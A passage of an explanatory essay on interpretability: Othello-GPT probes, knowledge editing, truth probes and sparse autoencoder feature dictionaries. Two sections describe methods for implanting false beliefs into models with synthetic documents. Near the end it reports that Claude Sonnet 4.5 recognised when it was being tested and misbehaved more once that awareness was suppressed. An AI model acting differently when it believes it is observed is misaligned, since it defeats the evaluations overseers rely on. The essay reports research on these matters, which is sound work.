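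*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) provides better evidence that structure matters. The researchers trained one network on two versions of Othello with the same rules but different names for the squares. The directions for the two boards had an average similarity of only 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. After the researchers rotated one set as a whole, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. They also gave the network a game in one version, rotated its activations partway through, and got nearly perfect predictions for the other version. So the relations among the inner states stayed the same when the names changed.

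The inner board is perhaps most like a form with 64 boxes, each holding one of three entries. It has word-like parts, because the same entry can go in any box. But these studies found nothing in it like "if" or "or", and no entry that means only "not mine". By the standards of Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, it has some properties of a language of thought and lacks others. This is largely to be expected, because a board game gives a player little reason to represent anything more complicated.

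### Many small rules

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the right board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. For that later part of the game, the finding conflicts with the simplest explanation of the probe results, which is that the network first works out the board and then applies the rules to find legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) attributes this two-step account to much of the earlier research.

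By then there are few empty squares, and a large share of them are legal moves. The network may therefore use shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square is at the edge of the board. But it still used the board late in the game, since errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11 when the researchers altered the board at that stage. The network seems to have more than one way to find a move.

The network also appears to build its inner board from many partial rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes 2024 work by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, who called what the network had learned a "bag of heuristics". For example, they found a neuron that responds after a move traps discs, and that helps change the discs' colour on the inner board. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, not just whether its top choice is legal. This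 probability rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at the 58th move.

The model could still have an internal board. A clerk who updates a ledger by rules of thumb still has a ledger, though it may contain more mistakes towards the end of a busy day.

A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games has a more serious problem. According to Cao and colleagues, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that it does not treat the same board as the same state. After one opening it predicts a move that it rejects after another, even though both lead to the same position. It also produces mostly invalid games if someone replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Its predictions must therefore depend on something besides the board. The original study had shown signs of this, since its best probes for a championship-trained model got 9.4% of squares wrong. So whether a network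 has learned a coherent board depends on the games it has seen, and we can't infer that it has learned one just because its moves are usually legal.

### When the activations carry everything

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in language models of the usual kind, any two different texts almost certainly produce different activations at the last word. The activation therefore determines the whole text, and nothing in the input is discarded. This makes probes harder to interpret. If networks discarded most of their input, a successful probe would reveal something that the network had kept.

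The proof considers the squared distance between the activations of two different texts. This distance varies so smoothly with the model's weights that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. It isn't zero for all weights, because one can choose weights by hand that give the two texts different activations. A model's random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the texts the same activations. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps, which can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume.

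Real computers round their numbers, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them, but the test results are consistent with it. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of texts and never found two with the same activation. They also used a program to recover texts from the activations at every position in GPT-2 Small. At each position, the program tried possible words until one produced the recorded activation, then moved on to the next. It recovered all 100 test texts without a mistake, in about 28 seconds each.

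The activation therefore determines anything that the text determines. If the text contains an RSA public key, the activation carries the secret primes behind it, because only one pair of primes multiplies to give that key, but nobody would conclude that the model knows the primes. The theorem also applies before training. Since the moves determine the board, even an untrained Othello-GPT carries the complete board. The probes did badly on the untrained network because they could not extract this information, although it was there.

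*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to a model's output. The probabilities a model gives to possible next words almost certainly determine the entire preceding text. If carrying information were enough for representation, a model's probabilities for the next word of a novel would represent every word on the previous page.

Nikolaou and colleagues say that their result provides "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses". It does rule out missing information as the reason a probe failed. But it also makes a successful probe less informative, because we already know that some decoder will succeed. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that there is a single correct answer and that the difficulty lies in computing it. Baker and colleagues accept that every hidden layer represents its input in the weakest sense of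 "represents". To learn anything specific to the model, a researcher has to limit the decoder, and the result is then about information usable by that decoder.

The theorem also implies that, in the championship model, two games that reach the same board by different moves always have different activations, even if the model tracks the board perfectly. We need to know whether the later layers ignore this difference, and a probe trained to ignore it can't show whether they do.

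### Evidence beyond decoding

Researchers now generally recognise that decoding is not enough. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list among the field's problems that probes detect correlations rather than causes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out what evidence each stronger claim requires.

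They first warn that every result depends on how one measures, as the two sets of labels for Othello illustrate. They also recommend that researchers treat their choice of what to study, such as a single neuron or a pattern across thousands, as a hypothesis that may be wrong. After finding that information is present, researchers should establish that the network uses it. Then they should work out what role it plays, how that role fits with others, and whether the explanation still holds in other conditions or networks.

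On this standard, BERT's final layer encodes phrase boundaries, but the model apparently doesn't use them. The Othello network does use its board, and the interventions give a good idea of its role. Researchers only partly know how the network organises the many rules that maintain and use the board. The result is fairly stable across networks, since *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports support for it from seven kinds of language model. It is less stable across training data, as the championship games show. Even recent studies often leave the later steps untested. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones, but they left it to future work to test whether the network uses that information.

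Interventions can mislead too, because the rest of the system responds to them. Suppose one component of a network adds 3 points to the score of a legal move, and a later component adds whatever is needed to bring the total up to 3. Normally the first component supplies all 3 points. If an experimenter removes it, the second supplies them instead and the output stays the same, so the first appears to do nothing. If the experimenter removes both, the score falls to zero. Researchers have found partial compensation of this kind in language models after removing attention heads, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount varies with the input.

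Something similar happens in brains. When experimenters temporarily silenced one side of a region that mice use to plan movements, its activity quickly returned to normal afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time for the movement. Either side seems able to restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

An intervention can also make a component look more important than it is. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to it recover their song. The sudden change apparently disturbs other circuits that can work without the region once they have adjusted. Random removals like those in the BERT study help detect such disturbances, but only if they are about as disruptive as the targeted intervention.

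An experimenter who edited only one layer of Othello-GPT could easily have made the opposite mistake and concluded that the network represented the board but didn't use it. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at the fifth layer, and by the sixth the network had changed it back. The edit lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predicted moves changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still draw on information from before the edit, or that the network may repair itself.

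## Writing a false belief into a language model

When researchers flipped a disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, they changed the network's activations, so the effect lasted only while it was processing that game. To make a language model treat a falsehood as true in every conversation, researchers usually change its weights. Developers want to correct a model's mistakes this way without retraining it, and some safety researchers want to control what it believes. These experiments resemble Dennett's story about wiring into Tom's brain the belief that he has a brother in Cleveland, except that researchers can ask the model as many follow-up questions as they like.

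### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model stores a fact. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model predicts "Paris". They recorded every activation, then ran the model again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Eiffel Tower", which usually stops it from predicting "Paris". They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a different activation to its recorded value, to see which ones brought "Paris" back.

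Across a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer 15 activation at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each word separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers look up facts about a subject once the model has read its name, and that attention heads later carry the relevant fact to the end of the sentence.

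Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one feed-forward layer as a memory. A list of numbers that stands for the subject, the key k, goes in, and a list that encodes facts about it, the value, comes out. The layer's weights W turn one into the other, so the value is Wk. To move the tower, the researchers find its key, k\*, and search for a new value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Rome" without changing how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". They then change the weights so that, for any key k,

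new output = Wk + a(k) · (v\* − Wk\*)

where a(k) measures how far k overlaps with the tower's key. For the tower itself a(k) is 1, so the output is exactly v\*. If another key has an overlap of 0.1, its output shifts by a tenth of the same amount, and if it has none, its output stays the same. The measure of overlap also takes account of which keys are common in ordinary text, in order to disturb other memories as little as possible.

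The method works very well on the edited sentence, with GPT-2 XL giving the new answer to 99.8% of 10,000 test questions. The edit also affects some different sentences. Meng and colleagues report that an edited model places the tower in Rome when asked about travelling there from Berlin, and suggests Roman sights nearby. They take this as evidence that the model has learned the fact and is not just repeating a sentence.

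However, *But is it really in Rome* found that the edit works only if the prompt names the Eiffel Tower. Given a prompt about Rome that didn't name it, the edited model wrote about the Colosseum, and depending on the prompt it could still place the tower in Paris. In another test, changing where "cheese" comes from didn't affect "fromage" but did affect some words for particular cheeses, such as "cheddar". The formula suggests why. A prompt about Roman sights never produces the tower's key, so the layer responds as before. The key for "cheese" presumably overlaps more with the key for "cheddar" than with the key for "fromage".

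An inner sentence of the kind Fodor had in mind would contain a symbol for the tower and a symbol for Rome, and a thinker could use it to answer questions about either. ROME creates something more like an index entry that can be found only under "Eiffel Tower". So its failures don't show that writing a sentence into a mind is impossible, because ROME doesn't write one. A successful edit also doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Researchers later found almost no correlation between where this kind of tracing locates a fact and how well an edit there works.

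### Does the rest follow?

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether a model's other answers are consistent with an edit. One edit adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. They counted only edits that had worked on the fact itself, and only questions about facts the model had gotten right before the edit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL after edits by ROME, by MEMIT (a version of ROME for many facts at once) and by MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes.

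| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Facts about the new object | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| The same fact by another route | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Facts that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

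The models did much better when the question used another name for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with at least 86.8% correct in every setting.

The last row is the most worrying. Adding a sibling should not change the model's answer about who someone's mother is, yet the edited models got most such questions wrong. So the edits also damage the model's existing knowledge. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on the model LLaMA and found that the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery", which is roughly how Tom responds when his friend asks for his brother's name.

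The best method on the benchmark was to put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question, leaving the weights unchanged. LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average with this method than with ROME. The model can evidently work out many consequences of a single sentence in its prompt, so its failures after weight edits can't all come from poor reasoning.

Later tests also found that the edits are shallow. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME scored much lower when questions reversed the edited fact or replaced a word with a synonym. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, found a gap of up to 24% between edited facts and facts that were supposed to follow from them. This is weak evidence, because they used small GPT-2 models that rarely got even the edited facts right.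 Some of their rules are also doubtful. Under one rule, a model edited to say that the actress Valerie Hobson was Australian should conclude that her husband was Australian too, which does not follow.

This points to a problem with all such tests. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, did someone move it, or did Gustave Eiffel build it there? Is there now a different tower in Paris? To stay consistent, the believer must give up some other beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which ones. A fair test therefore needs to specify more than the tower's new location.

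### Forty thousand documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of getting the model Llama 3.3 70B to believe 24 false claims. For each claim, they first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and likely consequences.

The most elaborate method was synthetic document finetuning. Another language model turned the description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true, and the researchers trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME. They applied it to the description one sentence at a time. The third was a system prompt, a set of instructions that a model reads before a conversation. For each claim, they used the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing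 as possible.

The claims fell into four groups.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
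| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and they discarded unclear cases. Prompting and training on documents both worked well on these tests, though less well for the egregious claims, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. Training on documents about inverse cube gravity even changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The implanted claims carried over from English documents to answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, whereas the edit to "cheese" had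 not carried over to "fromage".

Some of these consequences may have been in the documents, so we can't tell how many the model worked out for itself. But when the researchers made the documents less diverse, keeping the number at 40,000, the model used the claim much less when answering indirect questions, though it answered direct ones about as well as before.

In the second set of tests, the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a passage containing the claim, and had another model argue against them over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim. The model trained on documents usually kept it and argued back, citing details from the invented world.

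Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers varied how long another model, Qwen3-32B, reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that training a model to reason may not teach it to question its own beliefs, which would partly explain why the false belief persists.

The egregious claims were less stable. After training on an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to criticise a passage. As with the people Schwitzgebel describes, there may be no simple answer to whether the model believes the claim.

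In one experiment, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even though the model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Training prevented belief in all four groups of claims only when it used conversations in which the model was told to pretend that the claim was true. Training on documents is therefore more like Dennett's rewiring than like persuasion, because the model's assessment of the evidence has little effect on what it believes.

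A follow-up, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), found less general effects. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on other tasks. The choice of subjects may explain this. A program that controls an oven needs a temperature, so it is clear where a false one would be used, whereas the implications of a claim about factory farming depend on one's values.

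### Does it look true inside the model?

Researchers also test implanted beliefs with truth probes. The simplest kind subtracts the average activation for a set of false statements from the average for a set of true ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe classifies a new statement by how far its activation lies along that direction. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that moving activations along such a direction changes whether a model treats a statement as true, which is some evidence that the model uses the direction.

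The choice of training statements matters. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the things it mentions go together, like Paris and France, and −2 if they don't, whether or not the statement contains "not".

| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) |
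| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) |

A probe trained only on the first two statements has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). For "Paris is not in Japan" its total is 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6, so it classifies a true statement as false. It also misclassifies the other negation. With all four statements in the training set, the averages for true and false statements are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the direction is (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four correctly. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues found a similar two-part pattern in real models, which explains why some earlier probes had failed on negations.

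Probes trained on both statements and their negations can generalise quite well. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes one for Llama-3 8B that was trained on statements about Spanish translations and averaged 93.5% accuracy on other subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. But these are short, simple statements with agreed answers, and an implanted falsehood is a much less familiar case.

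Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on general knowledge and then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe labelled the false claim true and the real fact false. Implants made with documents and with prompts both passed this test for most claims, but not the most egregious ones. However, the prompted model often dropped the claim when challenged, so the probe may detect what the model currently treats as true, which could be a passing assumption.

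They then tried a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The implanted truths serve a similar purpose to control tasks, since a probe that merely detected synthetic training would misclassify them. This probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were claims implanted with documents in the two most plausible groups: all those about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about events before it.

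Slocum and colleagues take such a probe's success as a sign that the model "knows" the truth even if it doesn't say so. But they also note that the synthetic documents contain unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have been detecting how odd a claim seemed. A model could represent a claim as surprising and still believe it.

### What would make it a belief?

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a truth direction without labels. This is attractive because human labels might teach a probe what people say instead of what the model takes to be true. They gave a model each question with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", and trained a probe to assign each version a probability, p₁ and p₂, that made the following score as low as possible:

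(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5, which scores 0.25, compared with 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Across several models, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It doesn't identify which end of the direction is "true", because 0.1 and 0.9 score the same as 0.9 and 0.1.

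Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected in 2023 that truth is not the only property that passes this test. Being believed by most people, for example, is usually true of either a statement or its negation but not both. They also found that probes could score well and still be poor at telling true statements from false ones. Later that year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to film reviews, and the method tended to find Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

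Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an inner state a belief. It should be accurate, at least on subjects the model could be expected to know about. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't treat both a statement and its negation as probable. It should be uniform, meaning that the same kind of state represents belief on every subject, from cities to sums, and the model should use it. They accept that accuracy and coherence together are not enough, and that a state can meet the standards to different degrees. They also acknowledge that many accounts of belief, such as Schwitzgebel's, don't require an inner representation.

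These standards help interpret the experiments in *What happens when you train models on false facts*, which trained two sizes of Llama-3 on three false claims. The table gives the average probabilities that a truth probe assigned before and after training. The related claims are those that a false claim made more likely, and the last column gives the probabilities for their negations.

| Model and false claim | The claim itself | Related claims | Their negations |
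|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, how to bake cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| 3B, a new dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| 3B, arithmetic varies by place | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| 8B, how to bake cakes | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| 8B, a new dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| 8B, arithmetic varies by place | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

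The related claims moved in the expected direction in all three experiments with the smaller model, but in only one with the larger. The cake experiment with the 8B model at first seems to be a counterexample to Dennett, since the implanted belief grew much stronger and the related beliefs did not change.

But the probe was probably not measuring belief. The last two columns should add up to 1. For the 3B model and the dwarf planet, they add up to 1.20 before training and 1.25 afterwards, and in all three 8B experiments the total moved further below 1. The 3B model also gave the nonexistent planet a probability of 0.94 before training on any documents about it. A probe that is right about most simple statements can still fall well short of the standards on the statements these experiments are about.

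### Adding a belief by itself

Dennett held that adding one belief requires adding many others that cohere with it. ROME's failures seem to support him, but adding more sentences is not enough. Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit the whole description of the invented world, and more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help. The model could produce some of the sentences without connecting them into a coherent story.

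The prompts show that adding one sentence can also lead a model to draw its consequences. When told to "imagine that" a claim was true, LLaMA could answer many questions about a world it had never read about. A defender of Fodor would expect this if the system's reasoning can use the sentence. But prompted claims behaved more like suppositions than beliefs, so in Fodor's terms the sentence was not in the "belief box".

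How much else has to change depends on the claim, as with Tom's brother and the date of an obscure battle. Across the 24 claims, the probability the untrained model gave the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success on most of the tests. A golfer's decision to stay on one tour conflicts with very little, and a trained model can hold that belief much as it holds any other. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with most of physics, and training on 40,000 documents did not remove the rest of physics from the model. Dennett predicted that Tom would either take back his claim about a brother or contradict himself, and the model trained on false gravity did one or the other, depending on the question.

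## Dictionaries of features in language models

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for, which is a problem if a network sorts the world differently from us. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and few people would have thought to train a probe for fingers. Many researchers have therefore tried using a program to list the concepts in a network's activations, and then working out what each one stands for. A complete list would be something like the vocabulary of an inner language.

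A single unit, or neuron, in the network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for concepts in patterns across many neurons instead of using the simplest list, which would have one entry per neuron.

### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and a network represents several concepts at once by adding them up:

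activation = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here each w is the direction for a concept and each x is how strongly that concept is present. Researchers call a concept with its direction a feature. In a well-known example, models represent words as lists of numbers, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT also fit the hypothesis.

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, and a space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000. Language models presumably need more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which the paper calls superposition. This causes interference, meaning that a feature that is present also affects the readouts for other features.

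Suppose a plane contains three features at 120 degrees to each other: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The readout for each feature uses that feature's direction as its weights. When only B is active, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87), and the readout for A is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. A threshold that replaces negative readouts with zero removes this error.

| Active features | Readouts for A, B, C | After the threshold |
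|---|---|---|
| B | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B are both active, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, they cancel out, leaving the same activation as when none is active.

This arrangement is worthwhile only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, the triangle has an average squared error of about 0.004 per input, compared with 0.05 for a network that gives A and B directions at right angles and ignores C. If each is active on half of inputs, the triangle's error is 0.56, which is worse than the 0.5 from ignoring C.

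Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data and found that the networks switched between these strategies. When features were common, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions. When features were rare, they stored more, often arranging them in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The researchers said it was very unclear whether large networks do the same. But most concepts are rare. For example, few sentences mention Rwanda, and fewer mention both Rwanda and rugby. Spaces with thousands of dimensions also have room for many directions that are almost at right angles, so two features can interfere much less than A and B do.

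### Unpacking the features

Researchers mainly use sparse autoencoders to find features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

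x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are weights and the b's are biases. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and in some versions it also removes small positive ones. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training makes this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. S(f) is a penalty for using many features, such as the sum of the numbers in f. λ sets the weight of the penalty. A high λ gives short descriptions that rebuild the activation less accurately.

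Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts to find, and the features it learns have no names. To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model passages of text in which the feature is active and ask what the passages have in common. The English descriptions in these dictionaries therefore come from outside the network.

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and separately Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, used this method to find features that were easier to interpret than single neurons. A year later, Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the leading language models. The philosopher David Chalmers describes the results in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The largest dictionary had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. If the layer had 10,000 dimensions, as he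 supposes for illustration, that is 3,400 features for each dimension. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted them.

The best-known feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge, so the feature affects what the model writes as well as reflecting what it reads. But other bridges can also activate it, so its name may be too specific. The dictionary was also incomplete, since only just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own feature.

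### Is there one dictionary to find?

Bricken and colleagues had suggested that a large enough dictionary might contain a network's "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, mostly for the small language model GPT-2. If a network has one true list of features, a large enough dictionary should contain all of them, and its entries should not break down into simpler ones.

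Small dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary with 768 entries. Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions.

Larger dictionaries had the opposite problem, because many of their entries were compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the entries of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the entries, so the Einstein entry may contain more than these parts.

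The penalty for using many features helps explain the compounds. Suppose a network has one direction for "blue" and another, at right angles, for "square", both of length 1. An autoencoder can describe a blue square by setting these two features to 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. It can also set a single "blue square" feature, halfway between them, to √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the compound if the dictionary has room for it. The dictionary can then contain a "blue square" entry because of the penalty, even though the network has no separate concept for it.

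Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn substantially different features if they start from different random weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied this on a larger scale by training 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. Each dictionary had 16,384 entries, and they counted two entries as a match if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

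About 52% of the entries were stable, meaning that they had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. About 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Removing the unstable entries did much less damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions, than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable entries also tended to respond to superficial properties of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries.

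Training for longer reduced the unstable share to about 8% and then stopped helping. The share also depended on the type of autoencoder. Two types each accounted for 90.2% of the variation in the activations, but 11.8% of the entries were unstable in one and 3.8% in the other.

The unstable entries changed individually from one dictionary to the next, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not just noise. The triangle shows how this can happen. Suppose one dictionary describes a plane with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300. The closest entries are 60 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.5, so none match. Yet either dictionary can describe every point in the plane. For example, a point at 60 degrees and distance 1 is a single feature in the second dictionary and the sum of two features in the first.

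Some concepts may need more than one direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2's features for the days of the week form a circle. This fits the copy theory fairly well, because the order of the inner states matches the order of the days. A dictionary has to divide the circle into separate entries, much as someone describing a map has to divide it into sentences, and several ways of dividing it may be equally good. Usha Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that we should therefore expect dictionaries to differ.

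The network may still have individual features in such a region. Gerasimov and colleagues also made artificial activations out of 100 features they had chosen, with 80 spread widely and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The method could not pick out those 20 features, although they were just as real as the others.

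More worryingly, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the activations of untrained language models can still produce features with plausible automatic descriptions. An untrained network's activations still depend on its input, so a feature can be active mainly for certain words even if the network does nothing useful with them. A readable description is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned a concept, and a high probe score is poor evidence for much the same reason.

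Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stability of features does distinguish the two cases. With an untrained GPT-2, the automatic descriptions could still score highly, but few of the features were stable. They also built new dictionaries from the most stable features of many autoencoders. After brief further training, these accounted for nearly as much of the variation as ordinary dictionaries did.

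This is the best available defence of feature dictionaries. It suggests that GPT-2 has a large set of features that researchers can find repeatedly, but that in some regions the choice of features is partly arbitrary. Hu and colleagues cite the study as a case in which an explanation may hold for a whole region but not for individual features. However, an ordinary dictionary in the study left about 11% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and nobody knows how much of what matters is in that 11%.

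### Google DeepMind changes course

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and got them to reconstruct activations more accurately, but didn't know how much the improvement mattered. The remaining error showed no sign of disappearing. The team now prefers to judge methods by their performance on specific safety-related tasks.

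On such tasks, sparse autoencoders had mixed results. The team had expected a classifier built from readable features to work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it mostly did not. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that dictionaries were good for coming up with explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods did better.

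The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to misbehave in 0% of tests but had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations for two prompts, one about a test and one about a real situation, and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They needed only this one direction, and the features they had found with sparse autoencoders did no better.

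This comparison is somewhat unfair to dictionaries, because the researchers specified the concept for the simpler method, which is easier than finding many concepts without knowing them in advance. But if autoencoders had found the model's true concepts, we would expect their directions to be at least as reliable as one made from two prompts.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several, without saying that it is impossible. It credits dictionaries with helping researchers discover that a model represents which people and things it knows facts about. A partial dictionary is enough for many purposes, but not for showing that a model isn't planning to deceive anyone, because the plan might involve a concept that the dictionary lacks.

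### A vocabulary shared across languages

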